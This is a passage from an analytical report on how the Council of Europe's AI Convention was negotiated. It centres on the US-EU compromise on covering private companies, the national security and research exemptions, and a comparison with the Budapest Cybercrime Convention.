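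| C | States take all appropriate measures, including legislation, to ensure compliance | States take steps to address risks and impacts "progressively" |

Option A repeated the July text. Options B and C separated companies from public authorities, as the United States wanted, but neither was as permissive as its June proposal. Both required every state to take at least some action on companies, however limited. Option C was weaker in one respect, because the word "progressively" lets a state act in stages. The 1966 UN covenant on economic and social rights uses the same word to let states realise those rights over time as their resources permit. But Option C also kept companies within the treaty's general scope and called for steps that followed the treaty's requirements.

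By December, two of the three options under negotiation included a middle position between full coverage and none, which had previously been the only choices. The negotiators took another three months to agree.

In early January 2024, the Commission prepared to oppose the American approach. Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector* summarises its objection that this approach would leave human rights unprotected in the private sector. A treaty covering both sectors would also have matched the AI Act, which sets rules for public and private bodies. Commission officials told Hoxtell that they wanted to use the treaty to signal that companies have responsibilities too, even if states had flexibility in how to enforce them.

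Akin Gump reports that the plenary of 23 to 26 January ended in stalemate, and that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. The Council of Europe's official report does not mention or suggest a threat. It lists the activities of "both public and private actors" among the questions that delegations raised about the treaty's scope, alongside many smaller points of wording.

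By staying out, the five governments could have made the convention a mostly European treaty, although they could not have kept it from entering into force, since that takes only five ratifications and the EU states could easily supply them. This was a serious threat to the Council of Europe, which had promoted the project as a global standard. The threat carried more weight because one of the five, the United Kingdom, was a member state, and without it the treaty would not even cover the whole of the Council of Europe.

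The committee was also short of time. Hanne Juncher, a senior Council of Europe official, told the January meeting that it had to finish in March so that ministers could adopt the treaty in May, during the organisation's 75th anniversary celebrations. The deadline put more pressure on the Council than on the United States, which could have done without a treaty.

### Letters to the negotiators

The dispute was now public, and both sides wrote to governments that might still change their minds. CAIDP asked the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, to oppose an exemption for companies. Three industry groups, the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), the Chamber of Progress and the Developers Alliance, responded with a letter urging him not to support binding requirements for the private sector. They argued that ceding regulatory authority to an unelected European body would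 weaken American leadership in AI. SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts*, a repost of a Politico item, describes the exchange, but its headline reverses the industry's position.

The industry groups overstated what the treaty could do. The United States would have been bound only if it ratified, and each Party would have written and enforced its own rules for its companies. The Conference of the Parties can discuss how well a state is carrying out the treaty, but it cannot regulate an American firm. The groups had a stronger case if they feared political pressure, because a ratified treaty would have given campaigners in Congress a standard to cite.

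Civil society groups lobbied several governments against exempting companies. CAIDP began seeking support for a citizens' declaration on 23 January 2024, the day the plenary opened, according to the timeline in its *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Canada was one of the governments backing the United States. Canadian organisations and experts asked it to reject any exemption, as CADE's *Canadian civil society and experts rally against private sector carve-outs* reports. A broader open letter, ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, called on the EU and the negotiating states to cover the public and private sectors equally. Its signatories included Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and CAIDP.

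No account of the talks credits either side's letters with changing any government's mind. The United States had held the same position from the start, and the Commission already agreed with the NGOs about the principle. The letters may have made it harder for the Commission to accept a complete exemption, but that is a guess.

### The settlement of March 2024

The Commission tried to keep the opt-out by proposing a compromise that would be easier to accept. The treaty would have covered companies by default, but a state could have exempted them for a limited time, according to a law firm's account in the National Law Review, *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?*. The time limit would have let an American administration sign while Congress was still deciding. It would also have reopened the question of the exemption each time it expired, which is presumably why the compromise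 did not satisfy the United States.

The last meeting opened on 11 March. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* described the treaty as close to collapse. Negotiators reached agreement on 14 March, after the committee convened a late-evening plenary on the disputed points. CADE's *Landmark agreement reached on Council of Europe’s AI treaty* reports that the Commission and the US delegation did most of the negotiating over scope between themselves, although neither had a vote.

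The final wording combines parts of all the December options. Like Options A and C, it starts with a general scope covering every AI system with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Like Option B, it then applies the treaty directly to public authorities and those acting for them. The duty to address "risks and impacts" from companies comes from Option C, but without the word "progressively". The main addition is a compulsory declaration, which Hoxtell says the Commission argued for successfully.

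### What Article 3(1) requires

The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) contains the agreed text, which went to the Committee of Ministers the day after the talks ended. Its Article 3(1) has two parts.

Under subparagraph (a), each Party must apply the treaty to what public authorities do with AI, and to "private actors acting on their behalf". If a city hires a company to run software that looks for benefit fraud, the treaty applies to the company's work as it would to the work of city employees. The zero draft had already extended the public sector's duties to contractors, and the US proposal of June 2023 covered them too, so neither the Americans nor the Europeans had to make a concession on this part.

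Subparagraph (b) deals with all other private actors. Each Party "shall address risks and impacts" from their AI activities, in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. It can do this in either of two ways:

- **Apply the treaty's own rules.** The state applies Chapters II to VI to private actors. These chapters contain the general obligations, the seven principles, the remedies, the rules on risk assessment and the provisions on implementation.
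- **Take "other appropriate measures".** The state chooses its own means of addressing the risks and impacts.

The state must declare its choice to the Council of Europe's Secretary General when it signs or ratifies, and it may amend the declaration at any time. It may not use either option to limit its existing international obligations on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

For example, a bank might use an AI system to reject a loan application. If the state applies Chapters II to VI, and the system significantly affects the applicant's human rights, the state must have measures that give the applicant enough information to contest the decision and somewhere to complain. If the state relies on other measures, it still has to address the risk that the system discriminates, perhaps through an existing fair lending law, guidance from a regulator or a voluntary code for banks. But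 the treaty would not specifically require the state to give the applicant a way to contest the decision.

The explanatory report sets some limits on this freedom. A state must adopt or maintain measures to address risks, not just acknowledge them, though the measures can be voluntary and need not include new legislation. The drafters also expected states that chose their own measures to develop their approach over time, but Article 3 does not require this. A state that has applied the full chapters to its companies can also amend its declaration later and switch to lighter measures.

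### Is this really an opt-in?

Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in approach prevailed, reflecting significant American influence. This is right about Chapters II to VI, because the central American demand was that no state should have to apply them to ordinary companies, and none does.

The "opt-in" label fits the rest of subparagraph (b) poorly. Under a true opt-in, a state that does nothing has no obligation, but the subparagraph requires every Party to address the risks from private AI, and no declaration can remove that duty. Each Party must also file a declaration whichever approach it takes, whereas under the June 2023 proposal it could have stayed silent. The article has no provision for a state that ratifies without filing one. Such a state would breach the duty to declare but would still have to address the risks.

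The Convention requires each party to choose how it will address companies' use of AI, but it sets a low minimum for what the party must do. The European Commission lost the default under which the treaty's detailed rules would have applied to companies. The United States had to accept a general duty that its own proposal had left out. It also had to accept some of the publicity it had wanted to avoid, because each party must declare its choice. Still, a declaration that promises "other appropriate measures" is much less awkward for a government than one that announces an exemption for its companies.

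The value of the minimum depends on how strictly the Parties read "appropriate". A state with no AI law could point to its consumer protection rules and a voluntary code, and another Party would struggle to prove that this was not enough. Compared with the zero draft, the United States and its allies got most of what they wanted, but they got less than their own text of June 2023 would have given them. How much less depends largely on whether the other Parties later scrutinize how states meet the minimum.

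### The critics and the reply

Critics of the settlement argued that it was weakest on private companies. NGOs had warned during the talks that most risks to human rights come from how these companies design and use AI. AlgorithmWatch said that leaving companies out "would send a dangerous signal", as Hoxtell recounts.

The strongest official criticism came from the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), which unanimously approved an opinion on the draft in April 2024. The Assembly observed that private entities develop and deploy many AI systems, and said that treating them differently "creates a significant loophole". In the report behind the opinion, the Icelandic parliamentarian Ævarsdóttir (2024) welcomed the end of the negotiations and counted the treaty's global reach as part of its value. The Assembly did not ask the ministers to reject the treaty, but urged all member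 states to close the loophole themselves by choosing to apply the treaty fully to private actors. The ministers adopted the treaty in May and kept both ways of complying.

The Council of Europe's reply in effect denied that there was a gap. When it announced the treaty's adoption, it said that the treaty covers AI in both the public and private sectors and gives states two ways to comply when they regulate companies. This accurately describes Article 3(1), and critics who say that the treaty leaves companies out altogether are wrong. But it does not answer the Assembly's objection to the difference in what the two ways require.

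Supporters of the compromise can argue that its flexibility made room for outside states without taking much protection away from people in Europe. Member states that take the lighter option still face a firmer legal minimum than the United States does. The European Convention on Human Rights binds all 46 of them, and its court has long held that governments must sometimes protect people from harm by private parties. Article 3(1) of the AI Convention bars a state from using its choice to reduce such obligations.

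But those obligations existed before the AI Convention, so preserving them adds no protection for someone dealing with a private company. EU residents also have the AI Act, but the UK had no equivalent law, and its government had argued for the lighter approach throughout the talks. If the UK chooses "other appropriate measures", the treaty will not require it to ensure that a job applicant can contest a rejection by a private employer's software.

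## How much of the AI Convention's final shape was due to the observers?

The United States got most of what it wanted on private companies but lost the other major dispute, over national security. Hoxtell reports that American officials wanted the treaty to cover AI used for national security, while the EU insisted on leaving it out. Someone who read only the final text might guess the opposite, because the exemption seems to suit a country with large intelligence services. Lamont (2024), in *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty*, discussed the exemption alongside the compromise on companies but linked only the compromise to American pressure.

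Non-members cannot have caused everything that critics dislike in the treaty. Crediting them with a provision requires some evidence that they asked for it and that the members would otherwise have written something else. Such evidence is scarce because the published drafts show how the wording changed but not which delegations proposed the changes.

### National security and defence

In Hoxtell's account, the Americans had two reasons for wanting the treaty to cover national security. A government such as China's would then have to accept limits on how its security services used AI in order to join. And if the treaty was going to shape norms worldwide, they thought states that respect human rights should not use national security to exempt themselves from it.

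The argument about China is weaker than it sounds, because the Parties could have kept China out without covering national security. China took no part in the drafting, so it would need an invitation to join, and any Party could block that by refusing consent. Covering national security would still have spared the Parties an awkward refusal.

The evidence for the American position is also thin. Hoxtell's study draws on seven interviews, all from July and August 2025, more than a year after the talks ended. The argument about China comes from one interview, with a civil society representative. The argument about norms comes from the same person and a government participant whose country Hoxtell does not name. But campaigners were fighting the United States at the time over how the treaty should treat companies, so a civil society representative had little reason to flatter it.

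The evidence for the EU's position is better. The Council of Europe's zero draft of June 2022 excluded only national defence. It let states restrict some individual rights, such as the right to human review, where necessary and proportionate for national security, which implies that the treaty otherwise applied to security agencies. The Czech presidency pointed this out to EU governments in October 2022, in the Council of the European Union paper that gave them two versions of the Commission's mandate.

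The mandate that the Council of the European Union adopted in November covered only the EU's exclusive powers, so the Commission could not agree to include national security. The 27 governments had their own votes and could have accepted its inclusion themselves, but they evidently did not want to. Hoxtell notes that EU governments also widened the exemption in the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal had excluded only military uses, and the governments argued for excluding all security and intelligence uses as well.

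A law firm's article in the National Law Review also says that the Commission demanded the exemption to match the AI Act, but it does not mention any American resistance. Hoxtell cites this article elsewhere in his study, so the two accounts are not fully independent. The EU's insistence is well supported, but the claim that the United States opposed it is based only on Hoxtell's interviews.

The Council of Europe's draft of December 2023 fits his story without proving it. It contains four versions of a national security clause:

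- **Option A:** A state need not apply the treaty to AI that protects its "essential" national security interests, if the activity complies with international law and respects democratic institutions.
- **Option A2:** This is much the same, but without the condition about democratic institutions.
- **Option B:** The treaty does not limit the measures that a state itself "determines are necessary" for national security, consistent with its obligations under international law.
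- **Option C:** The treaty applies, but a state may restrict its provisions where this is necessary to protect essential national security interests and the activity complies with international law.

None of the four options would have fully covered national security. If the United States had asked for full coverage, it had lost by December. But it may always have wanted something like Option C, which keeps security agencies inside the treaty and requires the state to justify each restriction.

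The Council of Europe's final text gives states more room than Option A did. It drops the word "essential" and requires only that an activity be "related to" protecting national security. The December draft exempted activities "if" they complied with international law, but the treaty exempts them "with the understanding that" they do. A spy agency that broke international law would have lost the exemption under the December wording, but it is less clear that it would under the final wording.

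This also qualifies Hoxtell's claim that civil society secured the exemption's reference to international law. All four December options already had such a reference, and three made it a firm condition. Campaigners may have helped to get it into the text earlier, but the last round of talks weakened it. No published account names the delegation that asked for the weaker wording or reports that the United States gave way on security in return for flexibility on companies, though such a trade is possible.

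The exclusion of national defence was already in the chair's first draft, before the EU had a mandate and before Japan sent its written comments. ALLAI, a civil society group, attributed the exclusion in its comments to the Council of Europe's mandate, and the Council's Statute does place defence outside its remit. Japan asked how "national defense" differed from "national security", and doubted that anyone could separate military from civilian systems at the design stage, when the same technology can serve both purposes. The final treaty uses both terms without defining them.

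### Research

Governments on both sides of the Atlantic seem to have wanted the research exemption. Civil society groups asked for duties across a system's whole life, arguing that leaving out early research and development would weaken accountability and let developers build harmful systems unscrutinised. Hoxtell writes that officials broadly resisted because they feared detailed rules would hold back innovation, and that they argued the risks to rights appear when someone uses a system. His source for this is the Commission's representative. The law firm also reports that the Commission asked for a research exemption, again to match the AI Act.

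The zero draft applied some of its principles, including a duty to respect the need to protect the environment, to "any research". By December 2023, negotiators had three options for research. Option A exempted it unless someone tested or used the system in a way that could interfere with rights. Option B was similar but included an alternative sentence that would have kept research inside the treaty. Option C protected any research that complied with a state's own law, which would have let each government set the limit.

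The final text is closest to Option A. It exempts research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty would not normally cover a laboratory training a face recognition model on its own computers, but it could cover a test of that model on passengers in a railway station. A speaker in Digital Watch's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights*, a record of a panel on the treaty, also says that the clause limits coverage of research without excluding all of it.

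Nothing suggests that the non-members had to push for this. The EU's own law took a similar approach, so the members would probably have adopted something like this without them.

### The EU's delay and its aims

The EU had no vote in the committee, but its 27 member states did. According to a Euractiv report that Statewatch quotes, the Commission sent them a letter in August 2022 telling them to refrain from engaging further in the talks. The written comments that the Council of Europe collected in September are consistent with this. Only two EU states, Malta and Sweden, sent any, compared with five of the 19 other members. Most of those other members sent none either, so this is only weak support.

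Part of the delay was ordinary procedure. The Committee of Ministers ordered a binding treaty on 30 June 2022, the Commission asked for a mandate on 18 August, and EU governments granted it on 21 November. Three months is not long for 27 governments to reach an agreement. But Hoxtell reports that officials also slowed the talks on purpose. One of his two sources for this is the Commission's own representative, who had little reason to invent it.

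Campaigners objected in October 2022. CAIDP's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Treaty on AI* (2022) urged the committee to go ahead with the draft, since the earlier committee, with the support of EU states, had already dealt with many of the difficult issues. It also criticised the EU's proposal to "align" the committee's work with the EU's own.

The Commission and the governments disagreed on who should negotiate. In a statement accompanying the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), the Commission called the limits on its mandate "legally incorrect". It argued that the whole treaty, as drafted in the zero draft, might fall under the EU's exclusive powers. The governments kept the limits, and so kept their own say on subjects such as national security.

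The October paper includes draft instructions for the Commission, which can be compared with the final text to see how much the EU achieved. The EU wanted a treaty based on levels of risk, with controlled environments for testing new systems (regulatory sandboxes), independent supervision and the freedom for states to protect people more strongly. All of this is in the final text. The EU also wanted a "disconnection clause", under which EU states apply EU law among themselves, and Article 27 contains one. The December version of the clause had no conditions, but under the final version, applying EU law must not prejudice the treaty's purpose or its application to other Parties.

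The EU failed to get several other things it wanted. The draft instructions would have obliged states to support small and medium-sized companies, which the treaty does not mention. The law firm's account says the Commission also sought an exemption for law enforcement and a ban on uses such as social scoring, but the treaty contains neither. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) does let states take account of the special features of policing, migration and border control when they choose their measures, which partly gives the EU what it wanted for law enforcement.

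Hoxtell credits the Commission with putting the AI Act's main ideas into the treaty, including risk-based duties, notice to people dealing with an AI system, and sandboxes. But all three were already in the zero draft, nearly five months before the Commission had a mandate. The chair may have taken them from the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, which had been public since April 2021. In that case the EU influenced the treaty by legislating first, and its negotiators only had to defend what was already there.

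### Why EU governments accepted a weaker text

The AI Act would bind companies in the EU whatever the treaty contained, so EU governments gave up little at home by accepting a weaker treaty. Hoxtell's list of eight governments that put broad participation first matches the one in the law firm's article, which he cites, so the two lists count as one piece of evidence.

The same reasoning helps explain why the EU was so firm on national security. A French bank that uses AI to judge loan applications has to follow the AI Act with or without the treaty, but a French intelligence service does not, because the Act exempts national security. A treaty that covered intelligence services would therefore have been a new constraint on EU governments.

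The United States was in the opposite position, because the Biden administration could set rules for its own agencies but could not promise new laws for companies. Each side resisted most where the treaty would have gone beyond what its own law already required or allowed. The Commission spent months trying to keep companies covered, but the EU's governments could accept losing that argument because they had a fallback. They saw no similar fallback on national security.

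Some of the treaty's flexibility suited nearly everyone. The zero draft required states to take measures "in domestic legislation". The final text also allows administrative "or other measures", including existing ones. This helped the American administration, but also EU governments, which could point to the AI Act. Switzerland, a member state, had asked in 2022 for as much leeway as possible. The Americans pushed for flexible wording, but the members seem unlikely to have written a rigid treaty without them.

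### What changed in the last three months

The final round of talks, from January to March 2024, changed much more than the rules on companies. Comparing the December draft with the adopted text gives these differences:

| Subject | Draft of December 2023 | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Health and the environment | An article on preserving health, with "and the environment" in brackets | No article; both appear in the preamble, and public consultation should consider environmental effects |
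| Whistleblowers | An article on protecting them, all in brackets | Nothing |
| Remedies | States ensure remedies, with several phrases in brackets | States ensure remedies "to the extent" their international obligations require them |
| Bans | States create mechanisms for a moratorium or ban, in brackets | States "assess the need" for one |
| Publishing risk information | Required where appropriate, in brackets | Nothing |
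| Reporting by states | Nothing | A report within two years, then periodically |
| Federal states | A clause "to be drafted" | A federal state may limit its obligations, except for its central government |

Brackets in a treaty draft normally mark wording that the negotiators have not agreed on. Most of the provisions that the negotiators later dropped were in brackets, so they were already in doubt, but the duty to preserve health was dropped without having been bracketed. No public document names the governments that objected to that duty or to the article on whistleblowers.

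Hoxtell reports that the EU openly supported references to environmental protection in the explanatory report. This suggests that the EU did not lead the effort to remove the environment from the treaty, though it may have accepted mentions in the report as a fallback.

The change to remedies matters more to non-members than to members. The European Convention on Human Rights already obliges all 46 member states to provide an effective remedy, so the new limit takes little away from people in Europe. A state outside that system may have fewer obligations, in which case the limit leaves it with less to do. A non-member could plausibly have proposed the change for this reason, but benefiting from it does not show that one did.

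The federal clause raises the same difficulty. It is valuable to the United States, where state and local governments run most police forces, because the central government would only have to inform the states of the treaty and encourage them to follow it. But Canada and Australia are also federations, as are two members, Germany and Switzerland.

Some of the late changes strengthened the treaty. The negotiators added the duty to report. The December draft had left open whether states must "ensure" accountability or only "seek to ensure" it, and the negotiators chose the stronger version. They also extended the testing of systems, where appropriate, to significantly modified ones. They would probably not have made these changes if the non-members had simply worn the members down.

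### One observer's written objections

Japan is the only non-member whose comments appear in the September 2022 collection, and they allow a rough test of an observer's influence. Japan listed the provisions of the zero draft that it found "too ambitious", and doubted that states could carry them out. The list covered ten subjects. Nine ended up weaker or disappeared:

- **Gone from the treaty:** the right to a human review, the list of banned practices, the requirement that public bodies consider whether an AI system is necessary, and the common method for assessing risks. The Council of Europe later published such a method, called HUDERIA, as a voluntary tool.
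- **Weaker:** legal liability, technical safety, testing environments, notice that a person is dealing with an AI system, and the power to impose a moratorium or ban.

Only independent supervision survived in a strong form, in Article 26. Meanwhile, several provisions that Japan did not list remained almost unchanged, including those on privacy, public debate and digital skills.

Japan had no vote, and its record may overstate its influence, because it had singled out the most demanding parts of the draft, which any government would be most likely to resist. Some members had similar doubts. Sweden asked about the administrative burden of risk assessments and why the draft banned the particular practices it did. Malta thought that rules on social scoring did not belong in a treaty about technology. According to Statewatch, the United Kingdom was keen to avoid unnecessary burdens on companies.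 Turkey, by contrast, asked for more detail.

Japan's list of objections may therefore have predicted the outcome more than it caused it. The environmental duty also became weaker, although Japan had not objected to it. A better test would compare Japan's objections with those of all 46 members, but most members sent no written comments.

### What companies and campaigners got

Companies mostly wanted a treaty that fitted the rules they already expected to face. Hoxtell found that they asked for consistency with the AI Act and with the OECD's standards, including its definition of AI, and for duties that varied with each company's role. They got much of this without opposition because governments wanted similar things.

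In its comments of September 2022, Microsoft supported the general direction of the zero draft and welcomed its aim of narrowing the gap between the rules for public bodies and those for companies. The American demand to leave companies out was therefore not simply a copy of Microsoft's position. However, a company may welcome a broad aim in public and still be content when governments abandon it, and American trade groups later lobbied openly against binding duties.

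Microsoft had mixed results on the details. It wanted risk assessments to reflect how and where someone uses a system, and Article 16 requires this. It also asked for more emphasis on testing, which the final treaty includes. It wanted the treaty to divide responsibilities between the developers of AI systems and the organisations that use them, but the final text does not distinguish between the two. The negotiators also did not adopt its proposed safeguards for police use of facial recognition, such as independent testing and a published policy on how officers use it.

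Civil society groups had less success, and their main achievement was partly defensive. Hoxtell credits them with the duty to assess AI systems' effects on human rights, but the zero draft already contained such a duty. The whole article on risk management was in brackets in December 2023, so the duty may well have been in danger. Campaigners seem to have helped to keep it, but they lost the requirement to publish information about risks. They also won language on environmental impact assessments in the explanatory report, which helps courts and governments to interpret the treaty but creates no duties.

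The clearest American effect on the treaty is the choice it gives states over how to cover private companies. On most other subjects, either the EU wanted the same result or there is too little evidence to identify American influence. The table shows how well the available sources document each side's position and its effect on the text.

| Issue | US position | EU position | Outcome | Strength of evidence |
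|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Leave out unless a state opts in | Cover unless a state opts out | States must address the risks but choose how | Strong: draft texts, press reports and interviews agree |
| National security | Cover | Exempt | Exempt | Strong on the EU; weak on the US, with only two interviews |
| National defence | Not known | Exempt | Excluded, as in the first draft | Strong that the exclusion came before both sides' negotiating |
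| Research | Probably exempt | Exempt | Mostly exempt until a system is available for use | Moderate on the EU; weak on the US |
| Law enforcement | Not known | Exempt | No exemption | Moderate on the EU; nothing on who resisted |
| Banned uses | Not known | Ban some, such as social scoring | States assess the need for bans | Moderate on the EU; Japan and some members had doubts |
| Flexible duties | In favour | Accepted to attract more states | Flexible | Moderate: several members also wanted this |
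| EU law among EU states | Not known | In favour | Included, with limits | Strong: draft instructions and final text match |
| Health and the environment | Not known | Supported environmental language in the explanatory report | No separate duty | Weak on the EU; nothing on who objected |
| Whistleblowers | Not known | Not known | Dropped | None |
| Limits on remedies | Not known | Not known | Added | None, though the change suits non-members |
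| Federal clause | Not known | Not known | Added | None, though it suits federations on both sides |

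## What did the cybercrime treaty gain and lose by bringing in the United States?

The AI Convention's federal clause suits the United States, but no public document shows who asked for it. The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention, has a similar clause, and the American government explained in writing why it was there. Its parties must make certain acts crimes, including hacking, computer fraud and distributing child pornography online. They must also give their police the power to secure digital evidence, and help with one another's investigations.

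The United States helped write the cybercrime treaty without having a vote, won several concessions and then ratified it. Members therefore got the US participation they had made concessions for, which makes the case a useful comparison for AI treaties.

### An observer in the drafting

The Council of Europe planned from the start for a treaty that would reach beyond its members, so it brought Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States into the talks. An expert committee began work in April 1997. By December 2000, a year after its original deadline, it had held ten full meetings and fifteen drafting sessions, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001).

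The United States influenced the treaty before negotiations began. It took part as an observer in the Council of Europe projects that produced recommendations on computer crime in 1989 and 1995. The treaty's list of crimes draws heavily on the 1989 guidelines. Its network of police contact points, which must answer at any hour, follows one the G8 countries set up in 1998. The American contact point would be the Justice Department office that already served the G8 network.

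The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Council of Europe Convention on Cybercrime* (2005), a report recommending ratification, calls the United States "a leading participant" in the negotiations. American officials gave much of the credit for this to the negotiating committee's habit of adopting provisions by consensus. They also said they had obtained several important revisions after consulting companies and public interest groups. The officials were trying to build support for the treaty at home, so they had some reason to play up their role.

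During the cybercrime talks, the United States and other countries urged the Council of Europe to publish drafts, and from April 2000 the committee released a new version after each full meeting. In the AI talks, the United States wanted less openness. One possible reason for the difference is that American companies and civil liberties groups were worried about the police powers in the cybercrime treaty, and publishing the drafts helped to reassure them.

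### A clause for federal states

In the United States, federal criminal law generally covers conduct that affects commerce between states or with other countries, and leaves purely local matters to state law. A treaty that required every party to punish all hacking would have obliged the federal government to make some local acts federal crimes.

Article 41 of the Budapest Convention avoids this by allowing a federal country to make a reservation, a formal statement that changes what the treaty requires of it. The Council of Europe's explanatory report uses the United States as its example. An attack on a stand-alone computer, or on a network inside a single building, may be a crime only under the law of the U.S. state where it happens. If the attacker gets in through the internet, it is a federal crime. With the reservation, the United States can rely on federal law and does not have to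 fill the gap left when a U.S. state has no law against the local attack.

The clause covers only the chapter on crimes, police powers and jurisdiction, so a federal country must still help foreign investigators even if the evidence is in one of its states that does not punish the conduct. The federal government may not use the reservation to exclude or substantially reduce its obligations under that chapter. It must also send the relevant provisions to its states and encourage them to act.

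Strong evidence indicates that this clause was meant for the United States. Colin Powell, then Secretary of State, wrote in a letter printed in the U.S. Senate's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2003) that the drafters inserted it to make clear that existing federal law would be enough. He did not say in the letter which delegation proposed the wording, and other federations could use the clause too.

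The members gave up very little by accepting the clause. The drafters agreed that it would lead to only minor variations. This seems right for cybercrime, because most serious attacks use the internet and so fall under U.S. federal law.

### Racist content in a separate treaty

The drafters also considered making it a crime to spread racist propaganda through computer systems. The idea had significant support, but some delegations objected strongly on grounds of free expression, and the committee could not reach consensus. It referred the subject to its parent committee for an additional protocol, a separate treaty that parties to the main one may choose to join.

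The explanatory report does not name the delegations that objected, but the United States was very probably among them. The First Amendment protects most racist speech unless it amounts to a threat or an incitement to imminent violence. American officials took part in the talks on the protocol, concluded that the final text conflicted with the US constitution, and told the Council of Europe that the United States would not join.

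The protocol opened for signature in January 2003. It requires its parties to punish people who spread racist and xenophobic material through computers, make racist threats or insults online, or deny the Holocaust and other genocides, though it allows some exceptions. A state that joins only the main treaty has none of these duties.

The separation is less complete for evidence, because the main treaty's duty to share electronic evidence applies to any crime. A German prosecutor investigating a racist post could still ask American authorities for data about its author. But a party may refuse a request that would harm its essential interests, and executive branch officials told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that they would deny requests that impinged on constitutional protections such as free speech.

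Members that wanted rules on racist content could therefore agree on them among themselves, but they gained little power over material on American websites. Keeping the subject in the main treaty would not have given them that power either, since the United States could not have accepted the text without a reservation.

American law was not the only obstacle. Of the 46 Council of Europe members, 33 have ratified the protocol, seven have only signed it, and six, including the United Kingdom, Ireland and Hungary, have done neither, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Some of these governments might have hesitated over a single treaty that covered racist content, so putting it in a separate protocol may have kept some members in the convention as well as the United States.

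### What the United States got, and what it gave

The United States signed the Budapest Convention on 23 November 2001, the day it opened for signature. President George W. Bush sent it to the Senate in 2003, and the Foreign Relations Committee recommended approval in 2005. The United States ratified it on 29 September 2006. *From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) dates the ratification to 2007, the year the treaty took effect for the United States.

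The Senate committee proposed six reservations, including the federal one. Another lets the United States require serious harm before it treats damage to data as a crime. A third applies some of the rules on child pornography only as far as the US constitution permits. The committee also proposed several declarations, which the treaty lets states use to specify how they define certain crimes. For example, the treaty lets a state set a minimum number of stolen passwords or similar items that a person must possess before it is a crime, and US federal law sets that minimum at fifteen.

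With these exceptions, the United States did not have to pass any new law, so the rules on crimes and police powers required it to change almost nothing. The duty to help foreign investigators required somewhat more, but the country already had many bilateral treaties for this purpose.

The United States benefited mainly from what the treaty required of other countries. Powell argued in his letter that it would deny criminals "safe havens" by making other countries outlaw the same conduct and give their police the means to investigate it. American prosecutors could also use the treaty to get electronic evidence in cases unrelated to hacking, such as money laundering. A treaty with weak duties would have been of little use to them. In the AI talks, by contrast, the United States pushed for flexible duties on companies.

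The United States also gained a say over who could join later. Under the Council of Europe's usual wording, the Committee of Ministers could in theory invite a new state even if a non-member party objected. The Budapest Convention added an express requirement that all parties consent, which gave each non-member that ratified a veto. The Senate committee cared about this because it did not want the United States to end up sharing evidence with authoritarian governments. Members gave up little because they already followed this practice informally, but the written requirement made the treaty harder for outsiders to join.

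### Who has joined

The Budapest Convention came into force in July 2004, before the United States had ratified it. It had 11 parties in November 2005 and 82 by June 2026. The Council of Europe's *Parties to the Convention on Cybercrime* lists every Council member state except Ireland, 45 in all, and 37 non-members. Seychelles and Kazakhstan joined in September and October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime*, though the treaty takes effect for them in early 2027.

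| Treaty | States that have joined | Non-members among them | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention (October 2026) | 84 | 39 | Ratified in 2006 |
| First protocol, on racist and xenophobic content (June 2026) | 38 | 5 | Has not signed |
| Second protocol, on electronic evidence (June 2026) | 4 | 2 | Signed in 2022, has not ratified |

The five non-members in the first protocol are Benin, Morocco, Paraguay, Rwanda and Senegal. Canada and South Africa signed it but have not ratified, and Japan has done neither. Most non-members seem to want the police cooperation without the rules on speech, so the Council of Europe would probably have lost other countries as well as the United States if it had put both in a single treaty.

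It is harder to tell how many states joined because the United States was there. American participation makes membership more valuable because American companies hold so much of the world's electronic evidence. But of the 39 non-member states that have joined the treaty, 16 have done so only since December 2023, long after the United States did. Training and legal help from the Council of Europe also mattered. In the Council of Europe's *Report on the 33rd Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2025), the committee, which represents the treaty's parties, attributes much of their recent progress to this help.

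Wide membership has also left the committee short of money. Non-member parties do not pay into the Council of Europe's ordinary budget, so the committee relies partly on voluntary contributions. In November 2025 it warned that a funding gap could affect its work in 2026. It thanked Canada, Japan, Malta, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, for recent contributions, and the EU for co-funding projects.

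### Evidence across two privacy systems

Police investigating almost any crime may now need data that a company holds in another country. The usual route, a request from one government to another, can take months. The second protocol is meant to get police the data sooner. According to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe adopts second additional protocol on electronic evidence*, it allows authorities to ask foreign companies directly who registered a website or holds an account. It also speeds up requests between governments and provides for rapid help in emergencies.

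These tools created a data protection problem between the EU and the United States. EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries outside the EU, and the United States has no comparable general privacy law. EU governments needed safeguards for data that reached American police, but the United States would not adopt European data protection law for a protocol.

Article 14 of the protocol offers three ways to meet the need for safeguards:

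- **The protocol's own rules.** By default, authorities that receive personal data must follow a detailed set of rules. They may use the data only for certain purposes, must keep it secure and may not store it longer than necessary. People must have a way to seek correction and redress. A state can suspend transfers if there is strong evidence that the other is seriously breaking the rules.
- **An existing agreement.** If two parties already have a comprehensive agreement on data protection in criminal matters, that agreement applies in place of the protocol's rules. The EU and the United States have one, the "Umbrella Agreement" of 2016.
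- **Another arrangement.** Parties without such an agreement can decide together to rely on different terms.

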